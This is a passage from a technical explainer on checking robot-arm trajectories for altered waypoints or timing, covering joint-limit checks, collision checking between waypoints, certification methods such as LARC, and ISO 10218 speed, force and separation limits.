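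Singularities cause a related problem without any change of solution. At these configurations the tool loses a direction of movement, and joint speeds become large when a straight tool path passes near one, as Fakhari notes in *Trajectory Generation* (2024). The example arm has a singularity at a reach of zero, where turning the base does not move the tip at all. If the slide could draw in far enough, and the tip moved along a straight line past the base at a steady speed, the base would have to turn at a peak rate of

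turning speed = tip speed / closest distance to the base

At 0.25 m/s, a line passing 5 cm from the base requires the base to rotate at 5 rad/s, more than three times its limit. The line would have to stay about 17 cm away to be feasible at 0.25 m/s. The base exceeds its limit for only about 0.6 s in the middle of the movement, so a checker that tested only the two ends of the line would miss the violation.

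### Whether any timing makes a path feasible

A trajectory may fail because its timing is too fast or because its path is impossible. Time parameterisation can tell these cases apart by keeping the path fixed and searching for a timing that satisfies the limits.

Pham and Pham do this by putting the formulas for speed and acceleration along a path θ(s) into the torque equation, which gives

a(s) · s̈ + b(s) · ṡ² + c(s) = τ

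The vectors a, b and c depend only on the position along the path, and c is the torque needed to hold the arm still at that position. The torque limits at each position are therefore linear inequalities in s̈ and ṡ².

The TOPP-RA algorithm divides the path into small steps and works backward from the end. At each step, it finds the range of speeds from which the robot can still reach the end without breaking a limit. If this range is empty at any step, or if the range at the start does not include the robot's starting speed, the algorithm reports that the path is infeasible. Otherwise, it works forward from the start, using the highest acceleration at each step that keeps the speed within the range, which gives the fastest permitted timing.

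Slowing down fixes many failures because it shrinks the first two terms, each to a quarter of its size at half the speed. But it does not change c(s), so if the motors cannot hold the load still at some point on the path, moving more slowly will not get the arm past that point. Slowing down also cannot bring a joint back into its range or close a jump between two inverse-kinematics solutions.

The example path has a sharp corner at B, where the slide reverses, so the arm has to stop there to follow the path exactly. With that stop, the slide's limits mean each segment takes at least 0.81 s and the whole swing at least 1.61 s. The original plan allows 2 s, but the plan with halved times allows only 1 s, so the arm cannot carry it out without cutting the corner or exceeding a limit.

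Operators benefit from knowing how far a trajectory exceeds the robot's limits. Software by PickNik, a robotics company, reports the factor by which it would have to stretch the trajectory's timing to meet the limits, and which limit was the bottleneck. For the halved times at constant speed, the factor would be 1.14 and the bottleneck would be the slide's speed.

TOPP-RA applies the limits only at discrete points along the path, and Pham and Pham acknowledge that the motion may exceed them between those points. The possible error shrinks in proportion to the spacing between points, or to the square of the spacing in a more elaborate version. A checker can allow for this error by using closely spaced points and keeping a small margin below each limit.

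### Using the controller's own interpolation

A limit check, like a collision check, has to use the controller's own rule for filling the gaps between waypoints. A cubic segment that covers a distance D in time T, starting and ending at rest, has the form

position = start + 3D · (t/T)² − 2D · (t/T)³

Its peaks are the ones given earlier: 3D/(2T) for speed, or 1.5 times the mean, and 6D/T² for acceleration. Experimental Robotics (CS225A)'s *Minimum time required in tracking cubic splines* (2013), a course handout, turns these peaks into a minimum duration:

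T ≥ 3D / (2 · v_max) and T ≥ √(6D / a_max)

In the example, the slide's acceleration limit sets the longest minimum duration, 0.89 s per segment, so the original 1 s segments pass by only 0.11 s.

Suppose somebody shortens each segment to 0.6 s. A checker that assumes constant speed calculates 1.31 rad/s and 0.67 m/s, both within the limits, and approves the trajectory. But if the controller uses rest-to-rest cubic segments, the speeds peak at 1.96 rad/s and 1.0 m/s, and both exceed the limits.

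The velocity fields in a message can cause the same mistake. Suppose the example's message specifies a slide velocity of zero at A and 0.6 m/s outward at B, both within the limit of 0.7 m/s. To arrive at B moving outward, the slide has to go in past 0.5 m and come back, and its speed on the way in reaches 0.77 m/s. In a more extreme case from ROS, waypoints with inconsistent positions, velocities and accelerations make the motion overshoot badly.

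The message alone may not determine which rule applies. ROS documents an optional setting that fits one smooth curve through waypoints that contain only positions. In the example, the base passes B at 0.785 rad/s with the setting off and at 1.18 rad/s with it on. The setting affects only one of the two ways of sending a trajectory to the controller, so a checker has to know both the controller's configuration and how the message was sent.

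### Results for the example

The table gives the highest speeds each version of the example plan requires. The limits are 1.5 rad/s for turning and 0.7 m/s for sliding. The joint positions in all six versions stay within the range the original plan uses, except for the one extra degree at C.

| Trajectory | Constant speed | Rest-to-rest cubic segments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.785 rad/s, 0.4 m/s | 1.18 rad/s, 0.6 m/s | Passes |
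| Segment times halved | 1.57 rad/s, 0.8 m/s | 2.36 rad/s, 1.2 m/s | Fails |
| B deleted | 0.785 rad/s, 0 m/s | 1.18 rad/s, 0 m/s | Passes |
| C moved to 91° | 0.803 rad/s, 0.4 m/s | 1.20 rad/s, 0.6 m/s | Passes |
| B and C swapped | 1.57 rad/s, 0.4 m/s | 2.36 rad/s, 0.6 m/s | Fails |
| Point inserted at 45° and 0.8 m | 1.57 rad/s, 0.6 m/s | 2.36 rad/s, 0.9 m/s | Fails |

Halving the times breaks both speed limits even if the joints move at constant speed, which is the most lenient assumption. With cubic segments, it also requires accelerations of 18.8 rad/s² and 9.6 m/s², about three times what the joints can do.

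At constant speed, the slide's sudden reversal at B would require infinite acceleration, so a checker that applied its acceleration limit to this motion would reject the original plan too. The checker has to either model how the controller rounds the corners or require smooth interpolation, such as cubic segments.

The inserted point fails mainly because going there takes the arm half a second, which leaves only half a second to turn through 45 degrees and reach C on time. If the same person also delayed C to 2.5 s, the plan would pass with constant-speed segments, and the arm would still hit the post. The plan would fail with cubic segments, because the slide's speed would peak at 0.9 m/s.

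The plan without B easily passes the limit check, although it drives the arm into the post. With cubic segments, it needs only half the turning acceleration of the original plan. Any upper limit on speed or acceleration low enough to reject it would also reject the original. Detecting the fault requires a collision test that uses the position of the post.

The one-degree shift at C passes for a different reason: 91 degrees is a perfectly ordinary place for this arm to go.

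### Choosing the thresholds

A checker can use limits set by the motors, such as maximum torque, or by the task, such as the highest acceleration the payload can stand, a distinction made in lecture slides from Sapienza University of Rome. MoveIt's *Time Parameterization* explains how to set speed, acceleration and jerk limits below the values in the robot model, and how to scale the speed of a single motion by a factor between 0 and 1. The same configuration can switch limits off, so a checker should not take its thresholds from a file that the sender of the trajectory can edit.

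Limits set at the mechanical maximum allow much faster motion than the task needs. At constant speed, the example plan could run 1.75 times as fast before the slide reached its limit, and the arm would then carry about three times its normal kinetic energy. Limits fitted closely to the task would catch this speedup but would also reject ordinary changes. With a turning limit of 0.80 rad/s, the checker would reject moving C to 91 degrees, which needs 0.803 rad/s, even if an operator made the change because the workpiece had shifted. Moving C to 89 degrees needs less speed and would pass, although the hole would be just as far out of place.

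Planned improvements to a trajectory can greatly change its peak speed, acceleration and jerk. *Trajectory Optimization for Collision-Aware Redundant Robotic Multi-Axis Additive Manufacturing* (2026) describes software that smooths the joint motion of a 3D-printing robot. The software lowered peak speed by up to 18.8%, peak acceleration by up to 41.2% and peak jerk by up to 77.6%. Thresholds fitted to the smoothed motion could reject the earlier version of the same job, even though the robot was able to run that version too.

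A compromise for the example would be limits of 1.0 rad/s and 0.5 m/s at constant speed. An operator could then run the plan up to 25% faster without a new approval, but doubling its speed would fail the check by a wide margin. Franka Robotics offers a similar compromise for the first joint of its robot, with a simple limit of 2 rad/s over a reduced range instead of 2.62 rad/s with the position-dependent formula.

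A system also needs a rule for handling trajectories that fail the check. Some controllers reduce the command to the limit instead of refusing it. *Joint Safety Limits Explained*, a guide to joint settings, gives an example in which any command above 30 N becomes 30 N. Capping the command protects the motor but can change the path. If a controller capped each joint's speed separately in the plan with halved times, the arm would be at 43 degrees and 0.55 m when it should be at B. This motion would match neither the authorised plan nor the altered one, and the operator might see no error. Refusing the whole trajectory before the arm moves avoids this problem and leaves a record of the attempt.

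### A verification pipeline for 3D printing

*Kinematics-Grounded Agentic AI for Robotic Additive Manufacturing Process Planning* (Ge, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a planning system that includes many of these tests, built for a Universal Robots UR3 arm that prints plastic parts. A user describes the part and the goal in ordinary language, and a language model turns the description into a structured request. Conventional software does all the calculations that determine acceptance.

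For each candidate plan, the software first checks that the part fits on the build plate and generates the tool path. It then assigns times, with a maximum tool speed of 25 mm/s and a maximum acceleration of 25 mm/s², and solves the inverse kinematics at samples 0.01 s apart. It rejects the plan if no solution within the joint ranges puts the tool close enough to its target, or if any of the first five joints would have to turn more than 0.35 rad between samples. Among the remaining solutions, it chooses the one nearest to the previous configuration. Finally, it fits a smooth curve to the joint positions and ranks the plans by the jerk of the sixth joint, at the wrist. It then recalculates the top-ranked plan with samples 0.005 s apart.

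In one test, the user asked only for the lowest wrist jerk when printing a dogbone-shaped specimen. The system combined 16 internal fill patterns, five orientations and three positions on the plate. Of the 240 resulting candidates, 239 passed and one had no inverse-kinematics solution. The best plan had a peak wrist jerk of 354 rad/s³, compared with 761 rad/s³ for the worst plan that passed. The team also printed several parts on the real arm, using plans the system had selected for other requests.

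The system is a planning tool, and Ge and colleagues did not test it on altered trajectories. Its results still suggest that feasibility tests barely distinguish one reasonable plan from another. Replacing the best plan with the worst valid one would more than double the peak wrist jerk, and the feasibility tests would accept the replacement.

The 0.35 rad limit catches a jump between two inverse-kinematics solutions but would miss a joint that merely has to move faster than it can. Over 0.01 s, the limit corresponds to 35 rad/s, while most joints on Universal Robots arms can turn at only about 3.1 rad/s. The range and jump tests come before the smoothing, so the curve the arm receives can differ slightly from the positions that passed. Ge and colleagues state that their checks do not fully verify the robot's dynamics or its clearance from obstacles.

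*RoboBuilder* (Bhat, Uy and colleagues, 2026) used a similar filter to prepare assembly tasks for testing AI models that control robots. It generated a motion for each task in simulation, calculated joint positions within the arm's limits, and kept the task only if the grasp and the motion plan passed verification. When a starting layout failed, it rearranged the parts and tried again, up to five times. This left 280 single-step tasks and 15 longer assemblies. A feasibility check is enough for this purpose, because it only has to establish whether the arm can do the task. Detecting alterations is harder, because it requires judging motions that the arm can do but nobody authorised.

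## Checking for collisions between waypoints

The plan without B stays within all of the example arm's mechanical limits but still drives the arm into the post. To reject it, a checker needs the post's position and must compute whether the arm touches the post at any moment of the motion. A single configuration is easy to test, but a motion passes through infinitely many, and testing some of them does not rule out a collision at the others.

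### Testing a single configuration

The checker uses the joint values to calculate where each link of the arm is, then looks for overlap between the links and the obstacles, or between one link and another. Detailed models of the links make this slow, so many checkers use simpler shapes. A common one is the capsule, a cylinder with rounded ends, which *Real-Time and Accurate Collision-Free Teleoperation via Differentiable Constraint-Based Trajectory Planning* (2026) defines as the sum of a line segment and a ball. The gap between a capsule and an obstacle is the distance from the segment to the obstacle, minus the ball's radius. The capsules must contain the entire real arm, because a bolt that sticks out of its capsule can hit something while the check still reports a gap.

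The example arm is a thin line, so it needs no capsule, and the post is a circle seen from above:

gap = distance from the post's centre to the nearest point of the arm − 0.05 m

The gap is 0.52 m at A and at C, and 0.25 m at B.

### How samples miss a collision

Without B, the arm swings from A to C at full reach. Both ends are clear, but the arm overlaps the post between 41.4 and 48.6 degrees, which takes about 0.16 s at this speed. Suppose a checker tests the motion every 0.3 s. At 0.9 s the arm is at 40.5 degrees, 1.3 cm short of the post, and at 1.2 s it is at 54 degrees, well past it. Every sample is clear, so the checker accepts the plan.

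MoveIt's *Using Bullet for Collision Checking* demonstrates the same failure with a simulated arm. The hand starts just behind a box and jumps to just in front of it. Neither position is in collision, but a check of the movement between them detects a collision.

Shorter steps help, but no fixed step is safe for every obstacle and every speed. Testing every 0.2 s catches the example collision only because one sample happens to fall at 1 s. If the altered swing took 1.8 s instead of 2 s, the samples at 0.8 s and 1 s would fall on either side of the post and miss the collision. A post with a radius of 1 cm would touch the arm for only 0.03 s.

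Many planners measure the step in joint space rather than time. OMPL, an open-source library of planning algorithms, is MoveIt's default planner. OMPL's *State Validity Checking* explains that the standard motion check tests configurations at a set resolution, and that invalid ones may "escape undetected" if the resolution is too coarse. Its sample code sets the resolution to 3% of the size of the configuration space, which would be 10.8 degrees if that size were simply a 360-degree range of the turning joint. The swing from A to C would then be covered in nine steps of 10 degrees, with samples at 40 and 50 degrees, both clear of the post. MoveIt's *OMPL Planner* warns that a coarse setting misses small or narrow objects and that a very fine one makes planning very slow.

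Sampling remains common in research too. *Superfast Configuration-Space Convex Set Computation on GPUs for Online Motion Planning* (2025) uses fine sampling because it suits graphics processors, and acknowledges that parts of the resulting path may be in collision. *A Closed-Form Geometric Retargeting Solver for Upper Body Humanoid Robot Teleoperation* (2026) calls its collision check "continuous", but the check samples interpolated positions.

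Some software instead wraps a convex hull, the smallest shape without dents, around a link's positions at the two ends of a step. Tesseract, another robot-planning package, offers this check, and the MoveIt demonstration uses something similar. The hull contains everything a link passes through if the link moves in a straight line, but a turning link moves along an arc that bulges out of the hull. In the plan without B, the hull around the arm at A and at C is a triangle whose outer edge crosses the 45-degree line 0.64 m from the base, so the hull would miss the post by 11 cm. With 10-degree steps, the bulge shrinks to 3.4 mm and the hull check finds the post, although checking only the sampled positions at the same steps would miss it.

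### Letting the clearance set the step

If the arm is a distance d from the nearest obstacle, and no point on it moves further than d, it cannot hit anything on the way. LaValle's *Checking a Path Segment* (2020) uses this to choose step sizes. When only the base turns, the tip moves furthest, by at most the arm's reach times the angle in radians. The base can therefore safely turn through an angle of d divided by the reach.

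In the plan without B, the gap of 0.516 m at A allows a turn of 0.573 rad, or 32.8 degrees. The next safe steps are 7.6, 0.9 and 0.1 degrees. They shrink toward zero as the arm nears 41.4 degrees and never move it past the post. On an arm with several joints, the checker adds up the movement each joint can cause.

LaValle notes that some applications avoid such methods because they are harder to program and often slower. Researchers at Stanford University developed a version that refines the sampling only where the clearance is small. It never fails to detect a collision, and in their tests it compared well with fixed sampling at a suitable resolution.

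### Swept volume and the outer envelope

The swept volume of a motion is all the space that the robot's body occupies during the motion. For the plan without B, this is a quarter of a disc with a radius of 0.9 m, and the post is inside it. For the original plan, the outer edge follows the robot's tip, which moves in to a radius of 0.5 m at 45 degrees and then back out.

Real arms have more complicated swept volumes. *Safe Planning for Articulated Robots Using Reachability-based Obstacle Avoidance With Spheres* (Michaux, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes computing them exactly as analytically intractable. A checker can instead use a simpler shape, called an outer envelope, that fully contains the swept volume. If the envelope is clear of obstacles, the arm is too, but contact with an obstacle is inconclusive because the arm may never enter that part of the envelope.

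### How LARC certifies a trajectory

Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *LARC*, use envelopes to check trajectories that a planner has already finished. The name stands for lazy adaptive reachability certification. The method tries to prove that every link stays more than a chosen margin from every obstacle, in these steps:

1. Take a time interval, at first the whole trajectory, and place a capsule round each link where it stands at the midpoint.
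2. Calculate the furthest that any point of the link could move in half the interval.
3. Add this distance to the capsule's radius. The inflated capsule is the outer envelope for the interval.
4. Measure the distance from each envelope to the nearest obstacle. The interval passes if every distance is greater than the margin.
5. If the interval does not pass, split it in half and test both halves in the same way. After nine rounds of splitting, stop. If any interval is still inconclusive, the trajectory remains uncertified.

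The formula for the second step is

b = h · (a₁ω₁ + a₂ω₂ + …)

where h is half the length of the interval, ω is the highest speed of a joint during the interval, and a is an upper bound on the distance from that joint's axis to any point of the link. The sum includes every joint between the base and the link.

The method needs each joint's true highest speed, because sampling the speeds could miss the peak, just as sampling positions can miss a collision. Feng and colleagues treat the motion between recorded waypoints as cubic. A joint's speed is then greatest either at one end of a segment or where its acceleration is zero, and the software can calculate both exactly.

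Every moment of a certified motion lies in an interval that passed. At that moment, each link is inside its envelope, and the envelope is more than the margin away from every obstacle. Part of a shape cannot be closer to an obstacle than the whole shape is, so the link is also more than the margin away. This holds for every link throughout the motion.

### The method on the example arm

Between A and B, the turning joint moves the tip at no more than 0.9 × 0.785 = 0.707 m/s, and the slide adds 0.4 m/s, so 1.107 m/s is a safe upper bound. It is also a generous one. The two movements are at right angles, and the tip never actually exceeds 0.81 m/s. With no extra margin, five tests are enough:

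| Interval | Arm at the midpoint | Gap to the post | Largest possible movement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 s | 22.5°, 0.70 m | 25.9 cm | 55.3 cm | Inconclusive |
| 0 to 0.5 s | 11.3°, 0.80 m | 39.4 cm | 27.7 cm | Passes |
| 0.5 to 1 s | 33.8°, 0.60 m | 19.2 cm | 27.7 cm | Inconclusive |
| 0.5 to 0.75 s | 28.1°, 0.65 m | 20.9 cm | 13.8 cm | Passes |
| 0.75 to 1 s | 39.4°, 0.55 m | 20.8 cm | 13.8 cm | Passes |

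The three intervals that pass cover the whole second, with 7 cm to spare in the tightest one. The movement from B to C is a mirror image, so the full swing takes eleven tests: one inconclusive test of the whole two seconds and five tests of each half. Someone who knew beforehand that quarter-second intervals were short enough would need only eight tests, but people usually don't know this, so splitting on demand is useful.

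Splitting can never certify the plan without B, because the arm touches the post from 0.92 s to 1.08 s. Each interval's envelope contains the arm at every moment in that interval, so any interval that includes part of this contact has an envelope that touches the post and cannot pass. After nine rounds of splitting, each interval lasts 3.9 ms, and the 42 that are still inconclusive cover 0.918 s to 1.082 s. LARC tests both halves of every split even after one has failed, so an operator could see from its record which part of the motion to look at.

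The same check rejects the plan with the inserted point, the plan with B and C swapped, and the replayed old plan. It accepts the plan with C at 91 degrees. It also accepts the plan with halved times, because the arm follows the same path at twice the speed. The limit check rejects that plan, so it helps to run both checks.

### Results in simulation

Feng and colleagues tested LARC on a simulated AgileX PIPER, a six-joint arm, with a margin of 10 mm. The arm worked in open space, at two window-like openings and at a shelf. For each of 80 start-goal pairs, they made one trajectory with an OMPL planner and another that moved the joints directly from start to goal, ignoring the obstacles. As an independent reference, they used detailed models of the links to check 158,051 sampled configurations for collisions.

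| | Planned | Direct |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectories | 80 | 80 |
| Collision found by sampling | 0 | 21 |
| No collision found, certified | 58 | 54 |
| No collision found, not certified | 22 | 5 |

None of the 160 trajectories was an attack, but the direct ones resemble the plan without B because each has the endpoints of a planned motion without the detour. Most of the direct trajectories were still collision-free, so removing a detour does not always create a collision for a checker to find.

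LARC certified 112 trajectories, which included none of the 21 that collided. Taken alone, 21 cases are weak evidence, because a method that missed one collision in ten would still have about an 11% chance of catching all 21. The proof is a better reason for confidence, provided its assumptions hold.

LARC also raises false alarms. It did not certify 27 (19%) of the 139 trajectories in which sampling found no collision. Among the planner's own trajectories, the share was more than a quarter. The check is conservative because the capsules are larger than the links, the movement bound assumes that every joint's effect adds up in the worst way, and the margin is added to both. Some of the uncertified trajectories may also have come within 10 mm of an obstacle, which the sampling would not have counted as a collision. Splitting further would reduce only the movement bound. Feng and colleagues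 consider tighter shapes around the links the most direct remedy.

A failed certificate is poor evidence that somebody altered a trajectory. It is stronger evidence if the operators release only certified plans, because the calculation gives the same answer for the same inputs. If a plan passed yesterday and fails today, the trajectory, map, robot model or settings must have changed.

The team also tested each trajectory with 512 equal intervals, the finest division LARC can reach. The decisions were the same for all 160 trajectories, but LARC needed about a quarter as many interval tests. Its median runtime was 82 ms, against 801 ms for the uniform check, and the median speedup per trajectory was about tenfold. The speedup was 260-fold in open space, where a single test was enough, but threefold at the narrower window, so LARC saves the least time where the arm works close to obstacles.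 With 16 equal intervals, the uniform check certified 70 trajectories.

All these figures come from simulation. The team also filmed a real PIPER arm reaching among cardboard boxes, but only as an illustration.

### Planners that use envelopes from the start

Other researchers build envelopes into the planner, so it chooses only motions it can show to be safe. *Reachable Sets for Safe, Real-Time Manipulator Trajectory Design* (Holmes, Kousik and colleagues, 2020) introduced ARMTD, which makes a new one-second plan every half second. Each plan ends with the arm braking to a stop. If ARMTD cannot find a new safe plan in time, the arm finishes the previous one and stops. In 100 simulated scenes, ARMTD reached the goal 84 times, stopped safely 16 times and never collided. CHOMP, an older planner that penalizes collisions but does not forbid them, reached the goal 82 times and collided 18 times.

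When envelopes are loose, a planner may be unable to verify any motion as safe. SPARROWS, the planner by Michaux and colleagues, uses sets of spheres that fit the arm more closely. In scenes with 40 obstacles and the higher of two acceleration settings, it succeeded in 40 of 100 trials and ARMTD succeeded in none, with no collisions by either planner.

*Conformalized Reachable Sets for Obstacle Avoidance With Spheres* (Kwon, Michaux and colleagues, 2024) describes CROWS, which trains a neural network to predict the spheres. The network makes small errors, so the software enlarges each sphere by a buffer, at most 0.75 cm in the paper's tests. Because the software calculates this buffer from the errors on 100,000 random examples, the guarantee is probabilistic. If each of the arm's eight joint spheres has a 99.9% chance of being large enough, the guarantee for the whole arm in one time interval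 is about 99.2%. The guarantee also assumes that new motions resemble those examples, which may not be true of a motion chosen to cause harm.

All three planners establish that a trajectory is safe when they produce it. If the trajectory is altered later, that guarantee no longer holds, and the planner cannot detect the change. LARC takes any finished trajectory as input, so it can test the altered version.

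### When the assumptions fail

LARC's proof assumes that the obstacles stay still. If a worker moves the post into the arm's way after the check, the original plan is still certified, but the arm hits the post. Frequent replanning reduces this risk. Holmes and colleagues suddenly placed a box, a vase and a small drone in front of a moving arm, and ARMTD planned around them. Cameras tracked the objects, and the planner treated each as fixed while it calculated the next plan. Where people walk about, the robot also needs limits on its speed and its distance from them.

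The robot model must also accurately represent the arm and anything it is holding. If the example arm grips a rod that extends 30 cm beyond its tip, then at B the rod reaches the centre of the post, 0.8 m from the base. A checker that models only the arm would still certify the plan. The checker's curves between waypoints must also match the controller's. LARC's cubic curves would be wrong for a default ROS controller that receives only positions.

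LARC does not yet test whether the arm hits itself, and MoveIt's continuous check with Bullet does not support this either. ARMTD can include such a test, but with the other two, an operator would need a separate check to catch a changed waypoint that folds the forearm into the base.

LARC certifies a planned trajectory before the arm moves. The certificate does not allow for tracking error, which Feng and colleagues leave to future work. Holmes and colleagues cite controllers that keep each joint within about 0.01 rad of its planned position. At the example arm's full reach, an error of that size moves the tip 9 mm, nearly all of a 10 mm margin. The sample ROS configuration described earlier allows its first joint an error of 0.05 rad, which moves the tip 4.5 cm. A sensible margin therefore has to cover the largest tracking error the controller allows before it stops. The 7 cm to spare in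 the example would cover 0.05 rad of turning error together with 2 cm of slide error and the rounding at B.

Finally, the map has to be correct. Holmes and colleagues assume that the planner has a cautious estimate of every obstacle's size and position, and leave obtaining it to others. A checker that shares a faulty camera with the planner will repeat the planner's mistake. If the post is missing from the map, because the camera missed it or somebody removed the entry, LARC will certify the plan that omits B after a single test.

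## Limits on speed and distance around people

LARC's certificate assumes that obstacles stay still, but people move. A robot working near people therefore also needs the limits of the safety envelope, which apply during the motion. A safety controller compares the measured motion with these limits, so it can stop a dangerous altered trajectory without having to detect the alteration.

### What the standards cover

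ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 sets requirements for the robot itself (ISO, 2025), and Part 2 covers the finished installation, including its tools, fences and neighbouring machines (ISO, 2025). The 2025 edition also includes most of ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share a workspace with people.

The new edition avoids the term "collaborative robot" because only a whole application can be validated as safe for shared work. Part 2 includes the task program in the application, so an altered waypoint changes something the installer validated, even if the robot and the fences stay the same.

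*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2025 edition of the standard with the 2011 edition. A new Class I covers robots with a moving mass of at most 10 kg, a force of at most 50 N and a speed of at most 250 mm/s. All other robots are Class II and need more reliable safety functions. The standard excludes military, police, medical and household robots, so it does not cover the four-legged Vision 60 in the Spanish advisories when soldiers or police use it.

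### Zones, speed limits and stops

Part 1 lists four ways to restrict a robot's movement: mechanical, electromechanical, software-based and dynamic limiting. A software limit is a boundary that the safety controller enforces, and a dynamic limit can change during operation, such as when somebody opens a gate.

In the example, a software limit could forbid a reach of more than 0.7 m at angles between 30 and 60 degrees. The original plan stays within this limit, with a reach of 0.63 m at both edges of the zone and less in between. The plan without B enters the zone at full reach. If the safety controller takes 0.1 s to react and then slows the tip at 2.67 m/s², the arm turns another 10.5 degrees and stops at 40.5 degrees, just short of the post. A zone that started at 35 degrees would stop the arm too late. At twice the speed, the arm would need 33 degrees to stop, so even the zone that starts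 at 30 degrees would fail, because a zone only works up to the speed its designer assumed.

The 2025 edition therefore includes a safety function that monitors speed continuously. The best-known limit is 250 mm/s, which Hartmann and colleagues report as the maximum for Class I robots. It is also the traditional limit on tool speed in manual reduced-speed mode, which people use to program a robot from close by. In *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, an interview published by the automation company KEBA, Christian Leng names the handling of speeds in this mode as a welcome change. Installers should therefore check the 2025 text for the current rule rather than rely on the traditional limit. Keeping the tip below 250 mm/s in the example plan would lengthen the swing from 2 s to 6.5 s.

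When the robot breaks a limit, a safety function or sensor usually triggers a protective stop automatically, whereas a person triggers an emergency stop by pressing a button. The robot may also go into a monitored standstill, in which the motors stay powered while the safety controller checks that nothing moves. A restart interlock prevents the robot from starting again until someone deliberately resets it.

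### Limits on force and pressure

Some applications allow the robot to touch people but limit the force and pressure of the contact. Part 2 distinguishes quasi-static contact, where the robot presses part of the body against something, from transient contact, a short blow from which the body can recoil. It gives limits for both in an informative annex. Pressure needs its own limit because a force of 100 N does more damage through the corner of a gripper than through a padded surface.

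A simple model of a transient blow treats the body as a mass behind a spring. The peak force is

F = v · √(μ · k), with 1/μ = 1/m_robot + 1/m_body

where v is the closing speed, k is the stiffness of the body part and m is the moving mass on each side. Suppose the example's 5 kg tip hits a person's chest, with an effective mass of 40 kg and a stiffness of 25,000 N/m. At the original plan's top speed of 0.81 m/s, the peak force is 270 N. Halving the segment times doubles it to 540 N. A limit of 280 N would permit the first blow and forbid the second.

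A changed path can be as dangerous as a changed speed. It may bring the tool to a person's head instead of the chest, or trap a hand against the table where the authorised motion would only have brushed it. A safety controller that monitors a force limit still helps in these cases by ending the pressing, but it acts only after contact has begun.

### The separation distance

Speed and separation monitoring aims to prevent contact altogether. The robot has to come to rest before a person can reach it, which requires a minimum distance between them. Part 2 puts the calculation in a normative annex, so it is binding on anyone who claims to follow the standard. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) gives the terms as they appear in ISO/TS 15066:

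S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

The table gives them for a person walking toward the robot at 1.6 m/s and a system that takes 0.1 s to react. The robot then takes 0.3 s to brake from 0.8 m/s, or 0.6 s from 1.6 m/s at the same deceleration.

| Term | Meaning | Robot at 0.8 m/s | Robot at 1.6 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| S_h | How far the person walks before the robot has stopped | 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m | 1.6 × 0.7 = 1.12 m |
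| S_r | How far the robot moves before it starts braking | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 m | 1.6 × 0.1 = 0.16 m |
| S_s | How far the robot moves while braking | 0.8 × 0.3 / 2 = 0.12 m | 1.6 × 0.6 / 2 = 0.48 m |
| C + Z_d + Z_r | Allowances for a hand reaching past the sensor, and for errors in the person's and the robot's measured positions | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| S | Separation distance | 0.94 m | 1.86 m |

These speeds are close to the example arm's top speeds before and after somebody halves its segment times. The distance nearly doubles, and more than half of the increase comes from how far the person can walk in the extra time.

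The required distance also depends heavily on the assumed walking speed. *Distributed Virtual Model Control* assumes 0.8 m/s because its workspace is small. With a Universal Robots UR5 moving at 0.3 m/s, its values give about 0.35 m if the arm brakes evenly. If the person walked at 1.6 m/s, the same arm would need about 0.53 m.

### Fixed barriers and measured distances

Many robot cells use a fixed boundary, such as a light curtain that stops the robot when somebody walks through it. Suppose the installer places the boundary 0.94 m from the arm, the right distance for an arm speed of 0.8 m/s. If the arm is moving toward the boundary at 1.6 m/s when a person walks in, it can hit them 0.31 s later while still moving at about 1 m/s. The person can be hurt even though the curtain, wiring and brakes all worked correctly.

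The mechanical limit check rejects the plan with halved times but accepts the example plan at 1.75 times its original speed. At that speed, the plan requires a separation of 1.61 m.

For light curtains, another standard, ISO 13855, has a shorter formula, which *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) sets out:

S = K · T + C

K is 1,600 mm/s for a walking person and 2,000 mm/s for a reaching hand, T is the total time to stop, and C is 8 × (d − 14) mm, where d is the size in millimetres of the smallest object the curtain detects. The distance runs from the curtain to the hazard. If the installer measures from the furthest point the arm can reach, the calculation doesn't need to include the robot's own movement. With d at 30 mm, the example needs 0.77 m at the original speed and 1.25 m at twice that speed. The robot takes longer to stop under the retimed plan,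 so a curtain placed at 0.77 m is still too close.

A fixed layout is therefore safe only if something also limits the robot's speed or stopping time. Part 1 includes safety functions for both. With the brakes in this example, a stopping-time limit of 0.3 s would keep the arm at or below 0.8 m/s whatever trajectory it received. Robots without such functions come with measured stopping data for 33%, 66% and 100% of their maximum speed, load and extension. An installer who relied on the 33% speed data because the program was slow would have no protection if the program became faster.

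A monitor that measures the distance to the person can work without a fixed boundary. It turns the separation formula round to find the highest speed at which the robot may approach. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, give this as

v_max = √(v_h² + (a·T_r)² + 2a·(d − C)) − a·T_r − v_h

where v_h is the person's speed, a the robot's deceleration, T_r the reaction time, d the measured distance and C the allowances together. With the values from the table, the robot may approach at 0.8 m/s when the person is 0.94 m away and at 0.32 m/s when the person is 0.5 m away. At 0.26 m it may not approach at all. An arm moving at 1.6 m/s exceeds the permitted speed as soon as the person comes within 1.86 m, and the monitor slows it down. The waypoints do not enter into this calculation, so altering them cannot mislead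 it.

The monitor has to use the arm's actual speed. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes cells where a laser scanner monitors two fields. The robot runs at its nominal speed when nobody is in the outer field, slows in proportion as a person crosses it, and stops when the person enters the inner one. Because the distance only sets a fraction of the nominal speed, a retimed plan that doubles the nominal speed makes the robot move twice as fast at every distance, but the fields are still sized for the old speed. A separate speed limit would prevent this.

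### Filters that correct the command

A run-time safety filter can change a command just enough to keep it safe, instead of stopping the robot. One widely used method is the control barrier function. It starts from a quantity h that is positive when the situation is safe and zero at the boundary, such as the distance to a person minus a required minimum. The filter then requires

dh/dt ≥ −γ · h

The constant γ determines how quickly the robot may use up its remaining margin. Far from the boundary, h is large, so the robot may approach quickly. As h shrinks, the permitted rate shrinks with it, and at the boundary h may not decrease. If the robot starts on the safe side and always obeys the rule, it never crosses the boundary.

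Among the commands that satisfy this inequality and the joint limits, the filter picks the one closest to the original:

minimise |u − u_commanded|² subject to dh/dt ≥ −γ · h

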